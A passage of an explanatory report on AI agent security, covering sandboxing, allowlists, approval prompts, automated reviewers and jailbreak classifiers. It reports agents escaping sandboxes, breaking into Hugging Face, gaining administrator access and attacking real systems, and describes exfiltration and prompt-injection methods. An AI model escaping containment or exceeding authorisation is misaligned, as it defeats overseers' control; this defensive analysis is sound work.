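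Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could make an exception. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach.

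It moved local MCP servers to the host as well, partly because some of them have to work with other programs there. They now run like any other software the user installs, outside the virtual machine's limits. A company that relies on Cowork's isolation therefore has to decide which of these servers to allow. The isolation also prevents the company's security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

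### How an approved domain let files out

Cowork's network allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, through which programs use the company's models and file storage. An outside party reported that this entry alone was enough to let an attacker steal files. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, and it did not check whose account would receive the files.

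Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic could not make the same check on its servers because a Cowork upload looks the same there as any other customer's upload.

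The proxy's position may be a weakness, because code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable a check running inside it. Anderson required that a reference monitor be tamperproof. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would survive such a takeover.

Anthropic used to treat the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function an agent can reach through that domain. The change may make little difference for a site that only publishes documentation. But anyone can open an account with a typical file-sharing service, so a company that approves the service for downloads may also have approved uploads to strangers' accounts.

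The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives a similar example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. For Cowork, such a rule might allow uploads only to the account of the user who started the session. The new proxy does much the same by checking the token.

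An approved site also contributed to a flaw in ChatGPT that Willison described in October 2026. ChatGPT shows small web applications inside an enclosed part of its page. The security company Parameter Labs found that code could escape this enclosure and read a signed-in user's private data. The page accepted scripts from only a few outside sites, but one of them had a function that could return a script the attacker chose. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

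The standard parts of Anthropic's systems, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held up in these incidents, but a network filter that Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic concludes that companies should be wary of components they build themselves, which have faced far fewer attackers than widely used ones.

### Links that carry private data

When a browser requests a page, it sends the page's full address to the site, and the address can contain data. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car-search service that includes the fact that the user lives in London, which the user may be happy to share. In an attack, someone plants text that gets the agent to load an address containing something private, perhaps the address of an image loaded in the background, and the user may never notice.

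OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites does not solve this. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other sites, so a link that starts at a trusted site can end at the attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would click through without reading them.

OpenAI's defence, called Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. An automated crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts searches the public web and records the addresses it finds. When an agent tries to load an address, the application checks this record and loads the address automatically if it is there. Otherwise, OpenAI either shows the user the information the link would transmit and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link and tells the agent to try another way.

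This works because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something a user has just said in private. If planted text makes an agent add the user's home town to the address of a popular site, the longer address is probably new, so it fails the check even though the site is well known.

Many harmless addresses fail too. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. OpenAI uses the mechanism for page visits and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas, and for searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. Applications that users build inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for consent.

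Safe Url only limits what information an address can leak. A page at an approved address may still contain false information or a prompt injection. The check also would not have stopped the theft from Cowork, because the private data was in the uploaded files, not in the address.

As with CaMeL, a side channel remains, because an agent's choice of which public pages to visit can reveal a little information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests reducing this leak by stopping an agent from loading the same address repeatedly in one session. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about Safe Url and may build features without it. The second risk seems more serious, because a feature without Safe Url could leak far more than an agent's choice of public pages.

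### Files that take effect outside the sandbox

Filters on network traffic do not cover what an agent leaves on the computer. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported seven flaws that Pillar Security had found in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent did not have to break its sandbox.

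This can happen because a software project contains settings as well as source code. The settings control how other tools build, test or open the project, and some of those tools run code from the settings without asking for approval. These tools are older than coding agents, and their designers assumed that a person had written the settings.

| Cause | Products (number of flaws) | Vendor's response |
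|---|---|---|
| A program outside the sandbox ran code or settings that the agent had written in the project folder | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity flaw |
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of blocked operations, and the list was incomplete | Antigravity (1) | Google lowered the severity |
| The application approved a command by its name and ignored its arguments and side effects | Codex (1) | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward for a high-severity flaw |
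| A privileged service running in the background accepted requests from the agent | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI (1 shared) | Fixed |

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but judged the flaws hard to exploit, since an attacker would have to deceive the developer directly or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw. Google's reasoning is weak for a coding agent, because developers routinely download and open projects written by strangers.

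Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers between agents and other programs, so it benefits if customers think sandboxes are inadequate. The flaws are real, since the vendors either fixed them or accepted them as valid. But Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent able to write another system's future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place", because a sandbox with such a gap still blocks attacks that don't use the gap.

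They recommend that sandboxes deny everything by default and that helper programs run under the same limits as the agent where possible. NVIDIA found that many products sandbox only command-line tools and leave these helpers outside. Willison distrusts lists of safe commands. He prefers to limit the process that runs a command, and to assume that the command can do anything the process is permitted to do.

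A virtual machine does not remove this problem if programs on the host use the same folder. Cowork shares a folder with the user's computer, so other software can also access any file Claude writes there. The risk is probably lower for office documents than for programming projects, because fewer tools run files from a document folder. For code, it is safer to keep the project and all its tools inside the sandbox and have a person review any changes before they leave it.

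### Will capable models break out anyway?

All these defences depend on the agent being unable to break out. Critics of containment expect it to fail as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it. Anthropic has already seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task.

The best-known case became public in July 2026. OpenAI was training and evaluating models internally, with some of their safeguards switched off, when agents got around their network limits through a shared service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents, which no outside attacker was directing, also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

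Willison quotes a passage from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) in which Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the agents ran in separate sandboxes but could leave each other instructions in the shared service, and that these changed what the other agents did. Personal assistants are in a similar position because they share email, chat and documents. Green argues that this provides the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. One half is text that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on.

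OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions of this kind, though Green knew of no case outside tests. If he is right, strengthening each sandbox separately would not be enough, because every assistant could stay inside its own sandbox and still spread the instructions through messages it is allowed to send.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's setup broke known security principles. Blocking the agents' direct connections did not achieve complete mediation, which requires every action to pass through a check, because the shared service could make outside requests for them. The service's shared storage violated secure information flow by letting agents that were supposed to be isolated communicate. The setup also violated least privilege, because the agents needed the service only to download software packages, but it gave them much wider access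 to the internet. Cowork's allowlist had the same basic fault, because it too approved a route that could do more than the people who approved it intended.

Other evidence points to poor engineering. Green reports that an OpenAI team noticed unusual activity in late May but did not act, and that the company later rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have broken out of a similar sandbox if equipped for the job.

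Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the internet was available, so Claude did not have to break out. Better containment would have prevented these attacks without any change to the model.

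The reply is less convincing about unknown flaws. According to Green, OpenAI's agents also found and used several of those. A design can follow every principle and still fail if the software that enforces it has a bug. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that its guarantees depend on this software working correctly, even when the model itself attacks it. The practical response is to keep the software small, as Anderson recommended. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a test in which an ordinary virtual machine failed to contain a model skilled at hacking, but a minimal one designed for security contained it.

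These incidents involved models attempting security tasks, some with safeguards removed. A manipulated office assistant is more likely to misuse access it already has, as in the theft from Cowork, than to discover a new flaw in a hypervisor. An ordinary sandbox with narrow network rules still prevents a lot of damage from such an assistant. A company that runs cyber-capable agents needs much stronger isolation. Even after the July incident, OpenAI had to pause training runs of its latest internal model in September because an agent had reached an outside chatbot.

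Better isolation is less help against Green's worm, because an email assistant has to exchange messages with strangers. Applying the principles in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would mean using information-flow control like that of CaMeL and FIDES, which would also block some legitimate work.

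## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

Some legitimate tasks require an agent to act outside its sandbox, for example to install a package or publish a finished change, and somebody has to decide whether to allow it. Progent, CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two also rely on a person's approval when their rules can't settle a case. That approval protects the user only if the person pays attention to the request and understands it. Because people often don't, Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model make most approval decisions in their coding agents.

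### What a person approves

Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

Approval prompts vary by product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some prompts ask "Allow this action?" with no details, while most show the raw command on a single line. File edits may come with a preview of the changes, and a few products ask the user to approve a whole plan. A raw command can reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the study examined, 105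 involved a failure of user review. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

An approval can cover one exact action or a whole class of actions. Anthropic's *How we approach security* says that Claude Code users can approve an action once or allow it automatically. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" permits almost any action, because the agent can write a Python program to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands automatically, and that many of those rules were this broad. OpenAI found similar rules among Codex users, one of whom had permanently approved a command that launches a second Codex with its safety checks off.

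### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure is 97%. Many experienced users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to supervise by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Stepping in can correct a bad approach, but it can't undo an action such as uploading a file.

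A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses all of those, and also refuses 6% of the harmless ones as unnecessary, approves about 93% of all requests (0.99 × 0.94). A user who refuses 7% of requests at random has the same approval rate but approves about 93% of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests were harmful and how many of those each user refused.

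Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who were not told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%.

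The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. These two facts do not explain the decline during sessions as easily, and that decline is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention.

Working developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents reported this habit, compared with 43% of those who had not. These are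 self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, but they measure attention more directly than an approval rate does.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many plan rejections probably concern the approach rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that users read plans more closely than commands.

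### Why office workers need a different design

Claude Code's original approval prompts relied on the user being able to read shell commands. One of Anthropic's examples is a command that finds and deletes every file ending in ".tmp". A developer can see that it deletes files and check that it will run in the right folder. Most office workers couldn't tell what it does, so a prompt would make them responsible for a decision they can't evaluate.

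For this reason, Anthropic gave Cowork an always-on virtual machine instead of relying on users to judge commands. Users still decide which folder to share, but they can do that without knowing any commands.

Plainer prompts could also help, but there is evidence that they are not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Every prompt described the action in ordinary language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

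People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions. Those who reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and blocked about 40%. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", but the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

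Some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, so differences between participants may explain part of the gap. Unrequested actions were also not always harmful, and most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. But even the most cautious group let through two in five of the unrequested actions.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and new interactive sessions now start in it by default. In this mode, Claude can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. The user's permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as the rule for Python. A separate model, called the classifier, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

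The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent's explanations could mislead the classifier, for example by arguing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and outside text could contain planted instructions. If a planted instruction in a file leads the agent to try to send passwords to a web address, the classifier receives only the attempt to send them, and can block it because the user never asked for that. However, the classifier can't always tell where a value came from. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

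The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as leaking data, disabling logs, searching for credentials and changing shared systems without review. Users can lift some of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action. For example, "You can force-push" does not authorise Claude to overwrite a project's shared history unless the user also names the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. The classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outsider, even if the user asks. Users can also add limits, such as telling Claude not to publish anything yet. However, the limit may be lost if compaction removes that message from the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must stay in force.

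To save time, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. This second stage removes most false alarms but also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

| Anthropic's test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
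| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of these actions, based on the 17% miss rate. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to force-push.

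When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the application goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's newer results are better, but they come from different tests and don't show that auto mode now catches more than 83% of real overeager actions. The 89% figure is for obviously dangerous commands. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it was protecting.

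Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose the mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, considers only actions that Codex would otherwise have to ask the user about, mostly because they would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three,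 whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Text from files and web pages | Withheld from the reviewer | Reviewer sees relevant tool outputs |
| Agent's own messages | Withheld | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning withheld |
| Limit on repeated denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
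| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates are not comparable, because synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. If Codex's reviewer denies an action, the user can override the decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the override covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

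### Can an attacker mislead the reviewer too?

The reviewer is also a language model, so it may have the same weaknesses as the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on any model as the final barrier. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own tests that the reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands.

They reply that the reviewer has a narrower job. An agent under pressure to finish a task may treat a permission check as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic's design also withholds the attacker's text from the reviewer. Suppose planted text steers the agent in 1% of attempts, and the reviewer misses 5.7% of the resulting actions. If the two failures are independent, about 0.06% of attempts succeed. If the reviewer fails whenever the agent does, the rate stays at 1%. Withholding outside text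 should bring the rate closer to 0.06%, because the attacker can then influence the reviewer only through the agent's actions. This argument is weaker for Codex, whose reviewer reads tool outputs.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model it tested. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access turns off. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but their average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so the test gives little evidence of what auto mode added. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

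Both reviewers would miss some attacks even with better judgement. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attacker's prompt came from the employee, so a reviewer would have read it as the user's own request. Claude Code's ban on sending out secrets might have stopped the theft, but only if the classifier recognised it. Neither product reviews every file the agent writes, and most of Pillar Security's sandbox escapes began with a file the agent was allowed to write. Automated review is a reasonable replacement for approval prompts that people would accept without reading, but the agent still needs a sandbox.

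### Which decisions still need a person

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reversibility is a good way to decide which other actions should need a person's approval. A developer can undo a bad edit with version control, so approving it in advance adds little. Nobody can recall an email to a customer, and a payment or a deletion without a backup may also be impossible to reverse. Large purchases should need approval too, because only the user knows whether they are worth the money.

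An agent should also ask a person when it can't interpret a request with confidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to do so before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Asking about ambiguous instructions could also prevent some of auto mode's misses, since most of those came from misreading what the user had agreed to. Agents should also ask before unusual actions, such as a first payment to a new recipient, because OpenAI warns that its automated reviewer is more likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

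People will read these questions only if they are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls by agents on its public API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt its user eight times in 1,000 actions. Each question should describe the action's effect, not just the command. The banking assistant should show the recipient, account number and amount, and ask again if any of them changes before the payment goes out.

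## Filters, logs and detection

If an agent asks for human approval only before irreversible actions, nobody reviews most of what it does. Operators therefore add monitoring, which inspects text entering and leaving the model and records what happened. Filters can block an attack during a request, but operators learn of an attack from logs and alerts only afterwards, when money or data may already be lost.

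### Monitoring along one request

Suppose a customer asks a banking assistant to pay a bill saved as a file. The application can screen the customer's message before the model reads it, the file when a tool returns it, and the model's reply or tool call before either takes effect. Afterwards, it can log the request, raise alerts, limit how many requests an account may make and suspend accounts.

| Point in the request | What monitoring can stop | What gets past it |
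|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | A jailbreak, or an attack the customer pasted in | Instructions in the file, which the application has not opened yet |
| Tool result | A planted instruction, before the model reads it | False data, such as a plausible but wrong account number |
| Reply or tool call | Harmful text, a leaked password, an unusual payment | A payment that looks normal |
| After the request | Further attempts from the same account | The completed action, which it can only record |

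Developers who screen web pages can easily overlook other tools that use the network. Anthropic advises scanning the results of those tools just as carefully. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies between the agent and its tools can inspect each result before it enters the model's context. A small, fast model can inspect the results, though this still adds some delay.

Replies are hard to screen because chat applications usually display words as the model produces them. A filter then has to check an unfinished answer, and can only cut it off after the user has read the beginning. Tool calls are easier to screen because the application can hold them until the check is complete. The automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex work this way.

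### How a classifier is trained and where its threshold goes

The simplest filters search for fixed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Others are classifiers, models that score how likely each text is to be an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained its first filters against jailbreaks. Developers wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, and used it to generate many artificial examples. They also added many harmless texts to reduce false alarms.

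During training, the classifier gives each example a score *s* between 0 and 1. The penalty is −log *s* if the example is harmful and −log(1 − *s*) if it is harmless, so the classifier learns to give harmful examples high scores. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the application blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

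Raw scores usually overstate the probability of an attack, because attacks are far more common in training data than in real traffic. If the score were a true probability, the operator could derive the threshold from costs. For example, if a missed attack costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $1 of staff time, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 1,001. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by basing most of its thresholds on the false-alarm rate, setting them so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

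### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, and the filter catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94%, are actual attacks.

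In general, if *b* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. A filter that caught every attack would raise the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

An operator could require two filters to agree before raising an alert. If the second is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, both will flag about 90 attacks and 100 harmless inputs. The operator could instead check only inputs that lead to a risky action, such as a payment to a new recipient. The table is based on the assumption that 1% of inputs do so, including all 100 attacks.

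| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter on everything | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent filters that must agree | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| One filter, risky actions only | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Two independent filters, risky actions only | 90 | 1 | 99% |

These gains depend on the assumptions that the filters make different errors and that attacks lead to risky actions. Two filters that both misclassify security articles as attacks will raise the same false alarms. Checking only risky actions misses attacks that merely make the assistant give a false answer.

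Attacks are probably rarer than 1 in 10,000 on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the example filter's alerts would be real.

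The phrase search did much better, with 12,075 genuine matches out of 27,860 (43%). The phrases rarely appear in ordinary text, and many of the false matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. But an attacker can avoid a phrase search by using other words.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers screened the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around them by scattering a harmful question across harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. In January 2026 they described a new design that addresses both attacks.

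An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This made jailbreaks harder to find but used 50% more compute than the earlier system. To reduce compute use, researchers had a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. It computes a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Scoring every token of a long answer gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm, so they trained it on averages over 16 tokens. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier.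 The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
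|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is large and clear. The evidence for better robustness is weaker, because testers found only one jailbreak in the final system, which is too few to establish a rate. If that system were only as robust as the two-stage system without a probe, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find one jailbreak or none about half the time. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

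The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. The paper also measured the earlier design itself and found a rate of 0.073%. Relative to that figure, refusals fell by about a third. Adding the probe increased refusals slightly.

A jailbreak that gets past a filter may also produce a worse answer. Two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varied, attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

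### Why planted instructions are harder to spot

These results do not carry over to prompt injection. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can often recognise them from the exchange alone. But "Pay $400 to this account" could be an ordinary line in a bill or an attack, depending on whose account it is. To tell which, a filter may need information about where the text came from, what the user wanted and facts from outside the conversation.

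When a customer's bill contains a planted instruction, the filter has to remove the instruction or warn the model about it while leaving the rest of the exchange intact, because the customer still wants the bill paid.

OpenAI says that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, such as an email about restructuring that fooled ChatGPT in half of the tests. The email mixed ordinary tasks, such as checking budgets, with a request for an employee's name and address, which the assistant was supposed to submit to a "compliance validation system". The wording doesn't prove that this system is fake, so a filter would need information about whether the company uses it.

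OpenAI gives no miss rate for filters, and the 50% figure measures how often the email fooled the assistant. Other evidence supports OpenAI's argument. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks beat defences that had looked nearly perfect. In AutoDojo's tests, some adaptive attacks got past the PIGuard filter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites adaptive attacks that defeated detectors of planted instructions.

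### What "The Defense Trilemma" proves

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, offer a mathematical argument about wrappers, which process a prompt before the model receives it. Let *f*(*x*) measure how unsafe the model's response to prompt *x* is, and call the prompt safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*. A wrapper *D* replaces each prompt *x* with *D*(*x*). The researchers consider three properties:

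- **Continuity.** Similar prompts get similar replacements.
- **Utility preservation.** Safe prompts pass through unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < *τ*.
- **Completeness.** Every replacement is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < *τ* for all *x*.

They prove that no wrapper can have all three if the space of prompts is connected, meaning it has no gaps, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *τ* = 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 is not below the threshold.

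Letting through a prompt exactly on the threshold may be harmless if the operator has set the threshold cautiously. Another theorem shows that clearly unsafe prompts also get through if the danger rises steeply enough near the boundary, specifically if *G* > *ℓ*(*K* + 1). Here *G* is the steepness of that rise, *K* limits how quickly the replacement can change as the prompt changes, and *ℓ* limits how much danger the wrapper can remove for each unit of distance it moves a prompt.

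The proofs are computer-checked, so the main question is which defences they cover. Bhatt and colleagues use input classifiers as an example when introducing the problem, but they list classifiers that reject prompts among the exceptions. The theorem does not cover a filter that passes everything below a threshold and blocks everything above it, because the filter's behaviour jumps at the threshold and so is not continuous. It also leaves out fixed blocklists, output filters, human review and changes to the model's training.

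Real prompts are separate strings of text, so the researchers also prove a version that does not assume continuity. In this version, a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must give at least two different prompts the same replacement. This is a weak restriction, since a filter that replaces every attack with the same harmless message meets it by design.

Their own experiment shows how a wrapper can avoid the theorem. They mapped the responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo onto a grid and found 66 unsafe cells. A discontinuous wrapper left 55 cells unsafe when it could move a prompt one step, and none when it could move it eight. This wrapper used the measured danger of each cell, whereas a real filter has to estimate the danger of new text. Making that estimate accurate is the harder problem for most filters, and the theorem doesn't cover how accurate it can be.

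### When the model and its filter fail together

As with an agent and its automated reviewer, multiplying the failure rates of a model and its filter gives the right answer only if the two fail independently. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses the attack, given that it fools the model).

A filter can miss a much larger share of the attacks that fool the model than of attacks overall. Suppose 1% of attacks fool the model, and the filter misses 5% of all attacks but 60% of those that fool the model. Then 0.6% of attacks get past both, twelve times the 0.05% found by multiplying the two overall rates.

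A filter and the model it protects can be expected to fail on some of the same requests. The model is more likely to comply with a request that resembles normal business, and the filter is less likely to flag it. Both may also be language models trained on similar data. An adaptive attacker adds to the problem by discarding every attempt that either one stops.

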